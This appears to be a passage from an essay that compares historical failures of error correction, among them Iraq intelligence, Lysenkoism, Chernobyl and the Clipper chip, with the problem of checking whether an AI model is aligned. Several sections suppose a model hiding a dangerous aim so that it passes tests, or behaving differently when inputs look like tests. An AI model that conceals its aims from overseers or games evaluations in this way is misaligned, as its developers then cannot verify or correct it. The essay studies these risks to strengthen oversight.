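The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010) that better analysis would have made the agencies less certain but would probably not have reversed their conclusion. The commission's findings fit this view. Saddam Hussein had destroyed his weapons to get relief from international sanctions, but he left others unsure whether he still had them because he wanted to look strong. Only a handful of his closest advisers knew of some of these decisions.

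Even if Jervis is right, the failure could have done harm, because a government might wait for more inspections if its advisers think an enemy probably has weapons, but go to war if they claim to know. Similarly, an AI project that thinks its model is probably aligned has more reason to keep testing than one that is sure.

### What the reforms changed

Congress passed the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act in December 2004. It put a new Director of National Intelligence above the agencies, so the head of the CIA no longer led all of them. It also required the agencies to use alternative analysis, which means deliberately testing other explanations, for example by assigning a group called a red team to attack a conclusion. The agencies had such methods before the war, but nobody had used them to question whether Iraq had banned weapons at all.

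The commission wanted these groups to be "licensed to be troublesome". It also warned against red teams that only push toward more alarming conclusions, a fault it saw in the 1970s Team B exercise. A red team that reviews finished analysis is at best a partial remedy, because analysts need to test other explanations as they weigh each piece of evidence.

Other changes dealt with sources like Curveball. Agencies that collect intelligence had to check their sources' reliability before an estimate used them. The CIA began giving analysts fuller descriptions of its informants in September 2004. In 2007 the Director of National Intelligence issued Intelligence Community Directive 203, which set common standards for analysis. Analysts had to describe the quality of their sources, explain their uncertainty, separate evidence from assumptions and consider alternatives.

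In an early test of the reforms, the agencies concluded with high confidence in 2007 that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons program in 2003, reversing part of their 2005 judgment. After Iraq, it was encouraging that they could revise an alarming view. Critics objected that the estimate's opening judgment defined the weapons program narrowly and left out Iran's open enrichment of uranium, which could leave readers too reassured. In 2015 the IAEA also concluded that Iran's organised weapons effort took place before the end of 2003, although some work continued later. But one good estimate cannot show that the new rules were the cause.

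### Did analysis get better?

The best evidence on accuracy comes from Canada. In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) scored 1,514 forecasts by 15 government analysts covering the Middle East and Africa. The analysts had privately given each event a numerical probability, and experts from outside their unit judged whether it had happened. The analysts had put the probability on the correct side of 50 percent in 94 percent of cases.

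The analysts were also too cautious, which is the opposite of the Iraq error. Mandel and Barnes had to turn forecasts of 75 percent into 90 percent to match how often events happened. *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2017) extended the work to 3,622 forecasts, of which 2,013 could be scored, and found the same combination of accuracy and underconfidence.

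These results show that intelligence analysts can forecast well, but not that the American reforms worked. The results come from one Canadian organisation, with no comparison from before 2004. The 2014 study also left out about a fifth of the numerical forecasts because the outcomes were too ambiguous to score. Most importantly, the forecasts were mainly about events that could later be checked, whereas whether a government is hiding weapons may remain unknown for years.

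Analysis of Competing Hypotheses is one of the best-known techniques. Analysts list the possible explanations, compare each one with the evidence, and choose the one with the least evidence against it. This is supposed to stop them looking only for support for a favourite explanation. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, tested the technique by randomly assigning 50 British analysts to learn and use it or to work without it.

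The analysts had to decide which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to, given the size of each tribe and 12 facts about the man, such as the language he spoke. Nine of the 25 analysts who used the technique (36 percent) chose the most likely tribe, compared with eight of the 24 others who gave a usable answer (33 percent). Random guessing would be right 25 percent of the time.

The technique may even have distracted analysts from useful information. Only three of those who used it took account of the tribes' sizes, compared with 13 in the other group. But 20 of those who used it considered which facts best distinguished the tribes, compared with eight in the other group. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) examined the probabilities that analysts gave in the same experiment and found that those using the technique were less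 consistent and slightly less accurate.

This was a small experiment with an artificial puzzle and no unreliable informants, so it cannot show how the technique would have performed on Iraq. It does show that agencies should not assume a procedure works because it looks sensible. Yet Artner, Girven and Bruce (2016), in *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, found that American agencies did not systematically evaluate such techniques. In their small pilot study, reports that used the techniques covered a wider range of possible outcomes and implications, though the reasoning was sometimes hard to follow. The wider coverage is useful, but it does not show that the reports' judgments were more accurate.

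War on the Rocks' *Why Tradecraft Will Not Save Intelligence Analysis* argues that methods cannot replace expertise. The case of the aluminium tubes supports this, because a careful list of hypotheses would have been little help to rocket analysts who didn't know the size of Iraq's rockets.

Procedures also offer limited protection when leaders dislike the answer. In April 2025 the National Intelligence Council, which produces the estimates, judged that Venezuela's government was probably not directing the criminal gang Tren de Aragua. This contradicted President Trump's stated grounds for deporting alleged members under a wartime law. In May, Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, dismissed the council's acting chair, Michael Collins, and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof. Gabbard's office said the dismissals were a move against politicised intelligence. Whatever the motive,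 other analysts could see that the two had lost their jobs weeks after an unwelcome assessment.

### Judging a model's hidden aims

Developers checking whether a model is aligned face a problem similar to the one analysts faced in 2002. They need to infer its aims from ambiguous evidence, and a model with a self-concealing error may hide the evidence they most need. A clean test result is informative only if a badly misaligned model would probably have failed the test.

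Suppose a project sees a 10 percent chance that its model has a dangerous aim, and a safe model would pass a test 95 percent of the time. If a dangerous model would pass only 20 percent of the time, a pass lowers the estimated risk to about 2 percent. But if it could hide its aim well enough to pass 95 percent of the time, the estimate stays at 10 percent.

In 2002, the Iraq analysts treated a lack of evidence as a sign of concealment. The recent failures they remembered were missed threats, so they had reason to prefer a false alarm. The leaders of an AI project want to use their model, so they are more likely to treat a lack of evidence of misalignment as a sign of safety, and they might prefer missing a problem to raising a false alarm. Whichever mistake they prefer, they could guard against it by deciding before a test which results would change their minds.

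Layering would also be a danger. A project might trust a new model partly because an older model had checked it, and trust the older model because of an earlier safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use). A mistake in that safety case could carry over into every later one. As with Curveball, several reassuring reports might all depend on one unreliable source.

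AI developers have much better access to what they are studying than American analysts had before the war. The analysts could not question Curveball or search Iraq's factories, while developers can copy a model, run it thousands of times and change what it sees, as Anthropic did when it re-examined its hacking incidents. But the invasion settled within about two years whether Iraq had the weapons, whereas releasing a model might not reveal a well-hidden aim until it was too late to correct it.

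A single project could create its own version of the Energy Department, a team with separate expertise, full access to the model and the right to send its dissent directly to whoever decides on release. An equivalent of the IAEA would be harder to create from inside, because the IAEA's inspectors did not work for the CIA and could publish their conclusions even when the CIA disagreed.

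## What happens when a state decides scientific questions?

Soviet biologists risked prison or death for doubting the official view of heredity, while American analysts who doubted the official view of Iraq's weapons risked their jobs. In 1948 the Soviet state ordered its scientists to accept the theories of Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist whose school denied that genes exist, and genetics did not fully return to classrooms and laboratories until after 1964. Nobody has proposed an AI project that resembles this extreme case, but it shows what can happen when experts notice an error early and report it to leaders who don't want to hear about it.

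### The promise of a quick harvest

In the 1920s Soviet genetics was among the best in the world. Its leading figure, Nikolai Vavilov, travelled to about 50 countries to collect seeds and set up breeding stations across the Soviet Union. At the end of the decade, Stalin forced peasants onto collective farms, food ran short, and officials demanded quick results from scientists (Borinskaya, Ermolaev and Kolchinsky, 2019, *Lysenkoism Against Genetics*).

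Lysenko proposed vernalization, which meant chilling winter wheat seeds and sowing them in spring. Farmers normally sow winter wheat in autumn because it needs a cold spell before it will flower, but a hard frost can kill it. Botanists had studied vernalization since the nineteenth century without finding that it raised yields. Lysenko also believed that the treated plants would pass the change on to their offspring, which geneticists already knew to be false.

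In November 1929 four leading specialists called the technique promising but advised testing it thoroughly before farms used it widely. The government ignored them and in 1931 ordered its immediate use. Geneticists said they could produce new crop varieties in four or five years, while Lysenko said he could do it in two or three. After about six million people died in the famine of 1932–1933, the agriculture commissar told Vavilov to fully support Lysenko's work, and Vavilov did so in good faith.

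By 1935 vernalization had proved very laborious, and it sometimes reduced the number of seeds that germinated. Lysenko blamed enemies, an explanation that appealed to Stalin as he began his purges. Between 1936 and 1938 the state shot 12 of the 52 members of the national academy of agricultural sciences, and in 1938 Lysenko became its president. The following year he and his ally Isai Prezent complained to the prime minister that Vavilov was making anti-Soviet statements. The police arrested Vavilov in 1940, and he starved to death in prison in early 1943.

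Some biologists kept criticising Lysenko even after this, and in October 1947 he wrote to Stalin for help. He was already working with a branching wheat grown from seeds Stalin had given him, and he promised yields of 15,000 kilograms per hectare, about 20 times the usual figure. Stalin replied within four days that Lysenko's side had the only scientific theory in biology. He then personally reviewed Lysenko's speech for the academy's meeting in August 1948.

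Only eight of the 56 speakers at that meeting defended genetics. In his closing statement Lysenko announced that the Party's Central Committee had approved his report, and three of the eight immediately recanted. The others soon followed, except for the geneticist Joseph Rapoport, whom the Party expelled. That autumn universities dismissed 127 teachers, and in all several thousand people lost their jobs or their rank.

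Lysenko still has admirers in Russia, and some call him a pioneer of epigenetics, the study of how conditions such as famine can affect gene activity, sometimes across generations. But epigenetics does not overturn the principles of heredity he rejected, as MIT Technology Review's *When biology meets ideology* (2016) explains.

### Why failed trials did not count

Soviet biologists had noticed and reported the error by the mid-1930s, but those in charge refused to accept the correction. They also punished the people who had reported the error, which made later reports less likely.

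Lysenko's allies usually took over the posts that his critics lost, so each purge also changed who would judge his next claim. The new head of Vavilov's plant institute dismissed nearly all of Vavilov's followers. Lysenko's ally Prezent took charge of biology at Moscow State University and of a department in Leningrad. Officials withdrew and destroyed textbooks. They also destroyed strains of mutant organisms that geneticists had bred for research, which would have made it harder for anyone who still had doubts to run an experiment. Critics could not turn to journals instead. In 1952 a botanical journal published an article against Lysenko's views on how species form, but only with Stalin's permission.

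Lysenko also strongly influenced the field data. He rejected statistics and, according to the historian Valery Soyfer, relied on questionnaires that collective farms filled in. A farm manager had little to gain by reporting that an official campaign had failed, especially when failure might look like sabotage. The plant breeder Petr Konstantinov published unfavourable results from proper trials of vernalization in the 1930s, and he lost his post in 1948.

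Some of the successes were misleading too. Pavel Luk'ianenko had used genetic methods to breed a high-yielding wheat that resisted rust, a fungal disease, but he told the 1948 meeting that his work followed Lysenko's school. Other leading breeders pretended the same. This kept good wheat in the fields, but an official who looked only at the harvest would have concluded that Lysenko's theory worked.

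### Ideology, patronage and the harm to farming

Historians disagree about why the state chose Lysenko. David Joravsky, in *The Lysenko Affair* (1970), gave little weight to Marxist philosophy and blamed political bosses who wanted practical results and trusted their own judgment over that of specialists. Nikolai Krementsov, in *Stalinist Science* (1997), emphasized patronage more. Geneticists and Lysenko's followers both looked for powerful protectors, and the start of the Cold War helped decide which side won in 1948. Soyfer, a biologist who emigrated from the Soviet Union, put more of the blame on Lysenko's dishonesty and on the dictatorship that rewarded it.

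Ideology clearly had some influence. Borinskaya and colleagues note that Stalin believed organisms could inherit acquired traits. But he does not seem to have thought that every science had to serve a class. The historian Kirill Rossianov studied Stalin's handwritten changes to the 1948 speech and found that he had written a mocking question about mathematics next to a claim of that kind.

The case is more relevant to AI if Joravsky and Krementsov are right, because many organisations have impatient leaders and rival groups competing for their favour, but few enforce an official philosophy by imprisoning people.

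The harm to farming is also disputed. Soyfer considered it severe, while the American biologists Richard Levins and Richard Lewontin, who were Marxists, argued that crop yields showed no clear sign of it. Popular accounts sometimes blame Lysenko for the famine of 1932–1933, but forced collectivization and grain seizures were already devastating agriculture when he was still rising to power, and the famine helped his career. His effect on yields is hard to separate from Soviet farming's other problems, whereas the damage to biology is obvious from the lists of scientists who died or were dismissed.

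### Why physics escaped

Party ideologists were also suspicious of quantum mechanics and relativity, and officials planned a meeting to condemn them, but it never took place. Borinskaya and colleagues say only the military importance of nuclear research prevented it. Russian speakers quoted by *Physics Today* (1996) thought Stalin had not understood the bomb's significance until Hiroshima. After that, the atomic project became the country's first priority, according to *The Soviet Atomic Bomb* (2001).

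Several well-known stories describe how physics was saved. In one, Lavrenti Beria, who ran both the secret police and the bomb project, asked the physicist Igor Kurchatov whether to purge the two theories, and Kurchatov replied that the bomb depended on them. In another, which appears in a review of David Holloway's history *Stalin and the Bomb*, Stalin cancelled the conference and told Beria to leave the physicists in peace, since they could always be shot later. TheArticle's *Stalin's bomb* has the same line, but there Stalin is stopping Beria from arresting individual scientists.

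These stories come from recollections that disagree about what Stalin was refusing, so they are weak evidence of his reasons. It is much more certain that the meeting did not happen and that the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949.

The physicists were not free either. The police had arrested the theorist Lev Landau in 1938, before there was a bomb project to protect him. The Nuclear Museum describes constant surveillance of the bomb's designers and an atmosphere of terror. According to The Independent, Yuli Khariton, one of the project's leaders, could telephone Beria and tell him not to exile someone Khariton needed. This protected people who were useful to the project, but it did not give them the freedom to disagree.

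Physics had a foreign rival and had to pass a hard test in the outside world, which is one explanation for the contrast with biology. But farming faced a hard test too, and biology still had no protection when millions of people starved. A poor harvest could have many causes, including drought, bad seed and badly run farms, so Lysenko could always blame something other than his theory. Stalin could have blamed saboteurs for a failed bomb as well, but nobody could have reported it as a success.

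Foreign competition also affected physics and genetics differently. The Americans had shown that a bomb was possible, and Soviet spies had obtained their design. Stalin wanted a bomb too, so he needed people who understood the physics. Foreign geneticists were also ahead of Lysenko and said publicly that he was wrong, but during the Cold War their support made Soviet geneticists look disloyal. A rival seems to have helped only when the leaders feared what it could do. With only one country to study, we cannot tell how much of the difference came from the test, the rival, or Stalin's need for the bomb.

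An AI project run by a state could contain both situations. Its leaders could easily tell whether a model had solved a problem or broken into a computer, so they would have reason to protect the people who knew how to build such models. Evidence that a model was misaligned would be more like a poor harvest, with several possible explanations, some of which the leaders would prefer to others. The project could therefore be very good at improving its models' abilities while holding a false official view of their aims.

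### How correction came

The physicists later helped the biologists. In 1955 three biologists wrote a letter asking the Party leadership to end Lysenko's control of biology, and they collected signatures from more than 300 scientists. The signatories included Landau and the heads of the nuclear and space programs, whom the government could hardly dismiss as useless. Lysenko lost the presidency of the academy but stayed on as an agricultural adviser to Nikita Khrushchev, who had taken power after Stalin's death.

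Physics institutes opened genetics laboratories in 1956 and 1957. Rapoport, the geneticist who had refused to recant, returned to research at an institute of chemical physics. Sergei Vavilov, a physicist and Nikolai's brother, had earlier sheltered geneticists, but through compromise. As president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, he publicly endorsed Lysenko in 1948, and in exchange the authorities let the academy conduct its own purge, which was milder than the one in the universities. In his diary he called it all "so sad and shameful".

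Researchers abroad had discovered the double-helix structure of DNA in 1953, which made it plain even to non-biologists that Lysenko's ideas were absurd. The discovery might have made little difference under Stalin, but Khrushchev's government had relaxed censorship and was less likely to punish people for criticizing Lysenko's ideas.

Lysenko lost his protection when the Central Committee removed Khrushchev in October 1964. Yet the official who had chaired the 1948 meeting ran the agricultural academy from 1965 to 1978, and a tacit ban on criticising Lysenko lasted until the mid-1980s. Gordin argues in *Lysenko unemployed* against telling the story as a simple rise and fall. The details support him, since genetics returned to some institutes years before Lysenko lost his influence, and his followers kept their posts at other institutes long after he lost it. Correction took about 30 years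 from the first clear failures of vernalization, though a working alternative existed abroad the whole time.

Soviet officials could silence their own geneticists, but they could not stop foreign scientists from discovering the double helix. If one AI project led the world, its staff would have no comparable outside work to point to. They might still see that a method was failing, as Soviet farm workers did, but it would be harder to show that another method worked better. The project could give a second team its own computers and let it pursue a different approach, or help university researchers test other methods on smaller models. But the project's leaders could cut off the second team, and a method that works on a small model may not work on a large one.

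### Official views of AI risk

Governments already hold official views about the danger of AI, and these can change quickly. On 14 September 2026, President Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president (ABC News, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*, 2026). Fifteen days later, he announced that he and AI company leaders had signed an accord that included internal and external reviews (AP, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026).

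By November Trump was saying "I don't mind guardrails", provided that they did not put the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails*, 2026). Ten days after the Reuters report, he told Asian and Pacific leaders that AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management, but that the United States would not allow anything to "control and stifle" it (Business Standard, *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry*, 2026).

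Official language in China was more alarmed that month. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"), published in the Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi*, Qing Yuan (青原, 2026) wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraint, and that AI could develop unexpected goals and might even threaten human survival. Qing Yuan used these risks to argue for Chinese-backed international governance and against American export controls. Three days after the essay appeared, Xi Jinping described the digital economy and AI as engines of growth, according to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026).

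None of this is Lysenkoism. When the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI publicly called for a slower pace, Trump answered with angry posts, not arrests, and an essay in a Party journal isn't an order to researchers. But people running a state project would know what their president or Party had said about the risk. If the official view was that the danger was a hoax, a team that found signs of misalignment would have a harder time getting its report accepted. An official view that AI was close to escaping could cause the opposite mistake, if staff felt pressure to treat every odd result as an escape attempt. Frequent changes in the official view would make it easier to abandon a mistaken one, but they might also teach staff to wait until they knew what their leaders wanted before reporting anything.

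Private owners can impose conclusions too. A chief executive who decides a model is safe can move a sceptical team to other work or cut its budget. If the company had no competitors, the team's members would have almost nowhere else to continue their work, like Soviet geneticists in 1949, though they would not risk arrest.

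## Does secrecy slow the discovery of errors?

Soviet geneticists had foreign colleagues who understood their subject and could say publicly that Lysenko was wrong. The staff of a single AI project might not be allowed to tell anyone outside what they had built. A government that depended on the world's most capable AI would want to hide it from spies, and a private monopoly would also keep secrets. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks this secrecy would make a project likely to miss its own alignment errors.

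### Kokotajlo's argument

In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, Kokotajlo (2025) estimates that AI companies typically have a new capability for three to nine months before they announce it. He expects the leaders of an AGI project to wait longer. They would fear a public backlash, rivals speeding up and a government order to stop, and they would need fewer staff because the AI would do much of the research.

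In a secret project, a few dozen people would have to work out whether the newest models were aligned. A similarly small group of executives and officials would read their reports and decide which worries to take seriously. They would consult few outside experts, because each one might leak. If the president already knew about the project, a whistleblower would look like a traitor.

Kokotajlo says this group would face decisions like whether to let staff retrain a model so that they can monitor its thoughts, when retraining would take a lot of time and money and the model seems to be behaving well. The group would have approved the existing methods and would want to believe that they worked. Kokotajlo thinks the most likely result is a misaligned superhuman AI that its overseers believe is aligned. If that AI had broad access and permissions, a single self-concealing error could be catastrophic.

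He used to think openness was dangerous because it would speed up the race to build AGI. He now thinks rivals will race as hard as they can anyway, and that the Chinese government would probably learn of a secret American project. The Soviet Union learned about the Manhattan Project's work even though the project hid it from Congress.

He also came to think that a developer could be open about some things and secret about others. He proposed that the developer protect its models' weights but publish the test scores of its best internal models. It would also publish a safety case, invite comments on it, and let employees criticise it in public without asking permission. The developer would give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to every model it used internally.

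Kokotajlo estimates that his plan would put 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower into checking the models and the safety cases. But he concedes that the same few people would still make the decisions. The plan would therefore improve the noticing and reporting of errors, the first two steps of error correction, more than the third step, acceptance. He isn't confident in the overall argument and is even less confident in the particular policies.

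### What secrecy does to a search

The chance that someone finds an error depends on how many people look, what they can see, how skilled and independent they are, and whether they benefit from finding errors. Secrecy reduces the number of people looking, but its effects on the other factors are mixed. An insider with a security clearance can see far more than a member of the public, and a secret project may also hire the best people in the field. But its staff hear the same briefings, and they can't build a reputation by publishing what they find.

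To use invented numbers, suppose 40 insiders each have a 1 percent chance of finding a certain fault. If they search independently, the chance that at least one of them finds it is 33 percent (1 − 0.99⁴⁰). Now suppose 10,000 outsiders can only send the model questions, so each has a 0.01 percent chance. If they also search independently, the chance that at least one of them finds it is 63 percent. But if they all try the same few questions, they will do little better than one person, and if the fault never shows up in the model's answers, they won't find it.

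Secret organisations also keep information from their own staff, to limit what one leak can reveal. In the early 1950s, physicists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, because the government wanted to be sure that a bomb could not set the atmosphere on fire. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) reports that nobody directly told the experimenters why they were taking the measurements. People who don't know the purpose of a measurement can't easily notice that it is the wrong one. An AI project that divided information in this way could create a hidden profile by design, in which each team knows one worrying fact and no team is allowed to know them all.

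### What Chernobyl's operators did not know

On 26 April 1986, operators at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant in Soviet Ukraine pressed the button that was supposed to shut down reactor 4. Three seconds later, alarms showed its power surging, and within half a minute the reactor was wrecked.

Control rods slow a reactor by absorbing neutrons. In Chernobyl's type of reactor, the RBMK, most rods had a length of graphite attached below the absorbing part. When operators pulled a rod all the way up, water filled the bottom of its channel. As the rod came down again, the graphite pushed this water out, and because graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, the reaction at the bottom of the core briefly sped up. An emergency shutdown that lowered nearly all the rods together could therefore start by raising the power. IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992) concludes that this was probably a decisive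 factor, though nobody knows for certain what began the surge.

Soviet engineers had discovered the effect in late 1983, while starting up a reactor at Ignalina in Lithuania and reactor 4 at Chernobyl. The project's scientific managers warned that it was extremely dangerous. They proposed redesigning the rods and, until then, limiting how many rods operators could pull out completely. The chief engineering organisation told every plant with an RBMK that it intended to impose such limits, but it never did, and the matter was apparently forgotten.

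An earlier warning came in 1975, when an accident at an RBMK reactor near Leningrad released radioactivity. Officials blamed a manufacturing defect in a fuel channel. The ministry responsible for the reactor's design afterwards set up a commission, which understood that the design was at fault, but nobody told the people in charge of running the other RBMKs. Until 1984, the state's nuclear safety regulator was a division of the same ministry.

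Chernobyl's operators made serious mistakes, including running the reactor with the equivalent of about eight control rods in the core when a rule required at least 15. But the designers had not told them that breaking this rule could make the shutdown system dangerous. Less than a month and a half after the accident, the authorities announced the main technical remedies, several of which engineers had proposed years before.

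Secrecy was only part of the problem. Someone had noticed the flaw and told the plants something about it, but the process failed mostly at the third and fourth steps, acceptance and repair. The designers knew about the flaw but had not calculated how bad its effects could be, so they did not realise it could cause a disaster.

The IAEA's safety advisers thought an independent technical review would surely have exposed the faults in the Chernobyl reactor's design. A rival reactor builder could have exposed them only with access to the design. At a meeting in Vienna in August 1986, Soviet experts blamed the operators and did not mention the defect in the control rods. The foreign experts found this account plausible and did not look for alternatives. Nuclear professionals elsewhere endorsed it too, according to Nuclear Engineering International. An AI project that published a safety case but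 let nobody test the model could mislead its critics in the same way, even if every sentence in the document were true.

### How an outsider broke the Clipper chip

In April 1993 the US government proposed a chip called Clipper, which would encrypt phone calls and data while letting the police listen in. The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the government, had designed the chip's cipher in secret. Each chip sent every message with an extra block of data that contained the message's key in a form only the government could unlock. The receiving chip decrypted a message only after checking that this block was valid.

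Matt Blaze was a young researcher at Bell Laboratories, part of AT&T, which was building a phone device around the chip. In *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (Blaze, 2011), he recalls that NSA staff briefed the laboratory and, to his surprise, let him and a colleague post a summary online. They then invited him to their headquarters, gave him sample cards containing a related chip, and agreed that he could publish whatever he found.

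Blaze asked how the chip stopped people from leaving out the government's block, while most other critics were arguing about whether to trust the government or about the cipher, which they could not see. He fed the chip altered blocks and found that it rejected almost all of them, even when he had changed only one bit. But the check was only 16 bits long, so about one random block in 65,536 (2¹⁶) would pass, and a computer could try random blocks until one did. The user would then have a strong cipher that the government could not unlock, which defeated the purpose of the chip.

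Blaze wrote up the flaw in April 1994, a year after the announcement. He never saw the cipher, the format of the block or the method of the check, which all stayed classified. He only needed to send inputs to the chip and observe the outputs. This is encouraging for Kokotajlo's plan, since researchers with monitored access to a model would be in much the same position. But unlike a chip that applies a fixed rule, an AI model might behave differently when its inputs look like a test.

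Reporting the flaw was easier than getting everyone to accept that it mattered. Some AT&T executives couldn't understand why one of their own researchers would publish it, but the laboratory's managers defended him. The NSA took it with good humour. On 2 June the government's standards agency, NIST (1994), replied that the "basic design objective" had been met. The government later abandoned Clipper, which had many other critics. A rival chip maker might also have found the flaw, but only with the same access and freedom to publish.

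### Secret work that got the answer right

The Manhattan Project successfully handled a much more frightening question. At a meeting in Berkeley in 1942, the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic bomb could heat the air enough for nitrogen nuclei to fuse, starting a reaction that would spread through the whole atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer took the worry seriously enough to travel to Michigan to discuss it with the physicist Arthur Compton.

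Hans Bethe, who went on to lead the project's theorists, found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculations. "I didn't believe it from the first minute," he said later, according to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*. In an interview published as Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, he recalled that Teller was quickly convinced. Teller then helped prove himself wrong in a secret 1946 report with two colleagues, which found that the hot air would always lose more energy as radiation than fusing nitrogen would release.

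That report came a year after the first bomb test. Before the test, the physicists had only estimates, because nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. Wiescher and Langanke explain that Teller's team assumed a higher chance of fusion than the Oak Ridge experiments later found, so the team's error was on the safe side. The team also left out a reaction in which neutrons from a bomb turn nitrogen into radioactive carbon. This reaction could not ignite the air, but by the 1960s bomb tests had doubled the atmosphere's share of that carbon.

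All four steps of error correction worked here without outsiders. It helped that the group included some of the world's best physicists and that they were willing to contradict one another. An independent rival could have checked the calculations but would probably have reached the same answer. The physicists could also use well-understood laws to set a limit on what might happen. Kokotajlo expects arguments with similar stakes inside an AGI project, but with "fewer calculations and more speculation", because there are no comparable laws for predicting what aims a model will acquire in training.

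Eight years after the report on the atmosphere, the same secret weapons program made a serious mistake. On 1 March 1954 it tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini in the Pacific. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*, the designers predicted an explosion of 6 to 7 megatons and got 15. Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and reached islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

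According to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*, the designers underestimated how much the fuel, in which 40 percent of the lithium was lithium-6, would add to the explosion. The usual explanation, which may be too simple, is that they expected only the lithium-6 to react and were wrong about the rest, which was lithium-7. Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, re-examine this "oft reported" story and note that both isotopes were already of interest in the 1940s and 1950s because they can produce tritium, a fusion fuel.

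Whatever the exact cause, nobody corrected the prediction before the test. The United States had a second weapons laboratory by then, also working in secret, but it did not prevent the error. University physicists could have studied lithium, but they didn't know which fuel the designers had chosen, so they had no reason to warn anyone. The explosion revealed the mistake immediately, but it also harmed other people.

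### When the insiders are years ahead

A closed group can also know about a danger long before the public does. Around 1974 a team at IBM developed the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which became the American national standard in 1977. About 15 years later, Biham and Shamir published a new way to attack such ciphers in *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems*. The attacker encrypts pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and studies how the difference changes as the cipher scrambles them. DES scrambles each block of a message in 16 rounds. The method could break a version with eight rounds in a few minutes on a personal computer, and versions with up to 15 rounds faster than trying every key.

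DES itself held up better because the IBM team had built in safeguards against this attack from the beginning, as Coppersmith revealed in 1994 in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*. The attack would need more than 10¹⁵ bytes of specially chosen messages to succeed. According to Bruce Schneier's *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition*, the designers had kept quiet because disclosure would have weakened America's lead over other countries in cryptography.

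Secrecy therefore did not stop the insiders from protecting their own cipher. But other people kept designing ciphers without knowing about the attack, and Biham and Shamir found that their method worked on a variety of similar systems. Outsiders also could not tell how much more the insiders knew. When Shamir challenged Coppersmith to say he had found no stronger attack on DES since then, Coppersmith did not answer.

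If only one project were building advanced AI, fewer outsiders would suffer from not knowing its safety methods, since nobody else would have a comparable model to protect. But if the project stayed silent about a problem, the public would be in Shamir's position, unable to tell whether the project had solved it or failed to notice it.

### Does openness help attackers as much as defenders?

Individual cases can't show how often secrecy hurts. Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, asked more generally in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent* whether access to a program's code gives more help to the people attacking it or to the people repairing it.

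Testers find the easy bugs first, so a large program improves slowly. After *t* hours of testing and repair, its failure rate is roughly *K*/*t*, where *K* depends on the initial quality of the code. Suppose that hiding the code makes every bug five times harder to find. Ten thousand hours of testing will then remove only as many bugs as 2,000 hours would have with the code visible, leaving a program that is five times easier to break. But the attackers can't see the code either, so they need five hours to do the work of one. The two effects cancel, so in the long run secrecy doesn't change how hard the program is to break.

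This result assumes that a program has many bugs, that they are independent of one another, that testers find them at random, and that someone fixes each one immediately. Anderson didn't think these assumptions always held in practice. Hostile testers find more bugs than the vendor's paid testers. A program that seems reliable after one person's testing often fails quickly when a second person tries it. Companies delay repairs that would embarrass them. For about 20 years, hardly anyone outside the payments industry looked at the processors that protect cash-machine codes. After researchers published the first attacks on them in late 2000, others soon found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective.

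Anderson's symmetry fails for alignment errors for a further reason. Hiding a program's code hinders its attackers as well as its defenders, but hiding an AI model from outsiders does not hinder the model. If training has given the model a dangerous aim, secrecy only reduces the effort people put into finding it. The design of the tests is an exception, because models learn from public text, and publishing every detail of the tests might help later models recognise them.

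The best statistical evidence comes from a change in access to genetically engineered research mice. The chemical company DuPont held patents on two techniques for engineering them, Cre-lox and Onco. Researchers who wanted mice made with either technique had to buy costly licences and report to DuPont every year. In 1998 and 1999 the US National Institutes of Health reached agreements with DuPont that replaced these requirements with a one-page form and a small fee. Access to mice made with a third technique, knock-out, did not change, so economists could compare the two groups.

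In *Of Mice and Academics*, Aghion, Dewatripont and colleagues (2016) traced later research on 2,171 engineered mice by following citations to the articles that first described them. After the agreements eased access to the Cre-lox and Onco mice, more new researchers began using them, and they studied a wider range of subjects. The American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016) reports that newcomers produced most of the additional citations. Easier access did not reduce the creation of new mice, a possible concern about weaker patents.

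The study supports the idea that access brings in people who try different things, and a search for unexpected faults needs such people. But the economists counted new topics rather than corrected errors, and an expensive licence is a milder barrier than a security clearance. Mice are also harder to misuse than a model that can break into computers. Nobody has yet measured whether AI developers that admit more outsiders find alignment errors sooner. Counting the errors each developer discloses would not answer this question, because secretive developers disclose fewer.

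### Restricted models in 2026

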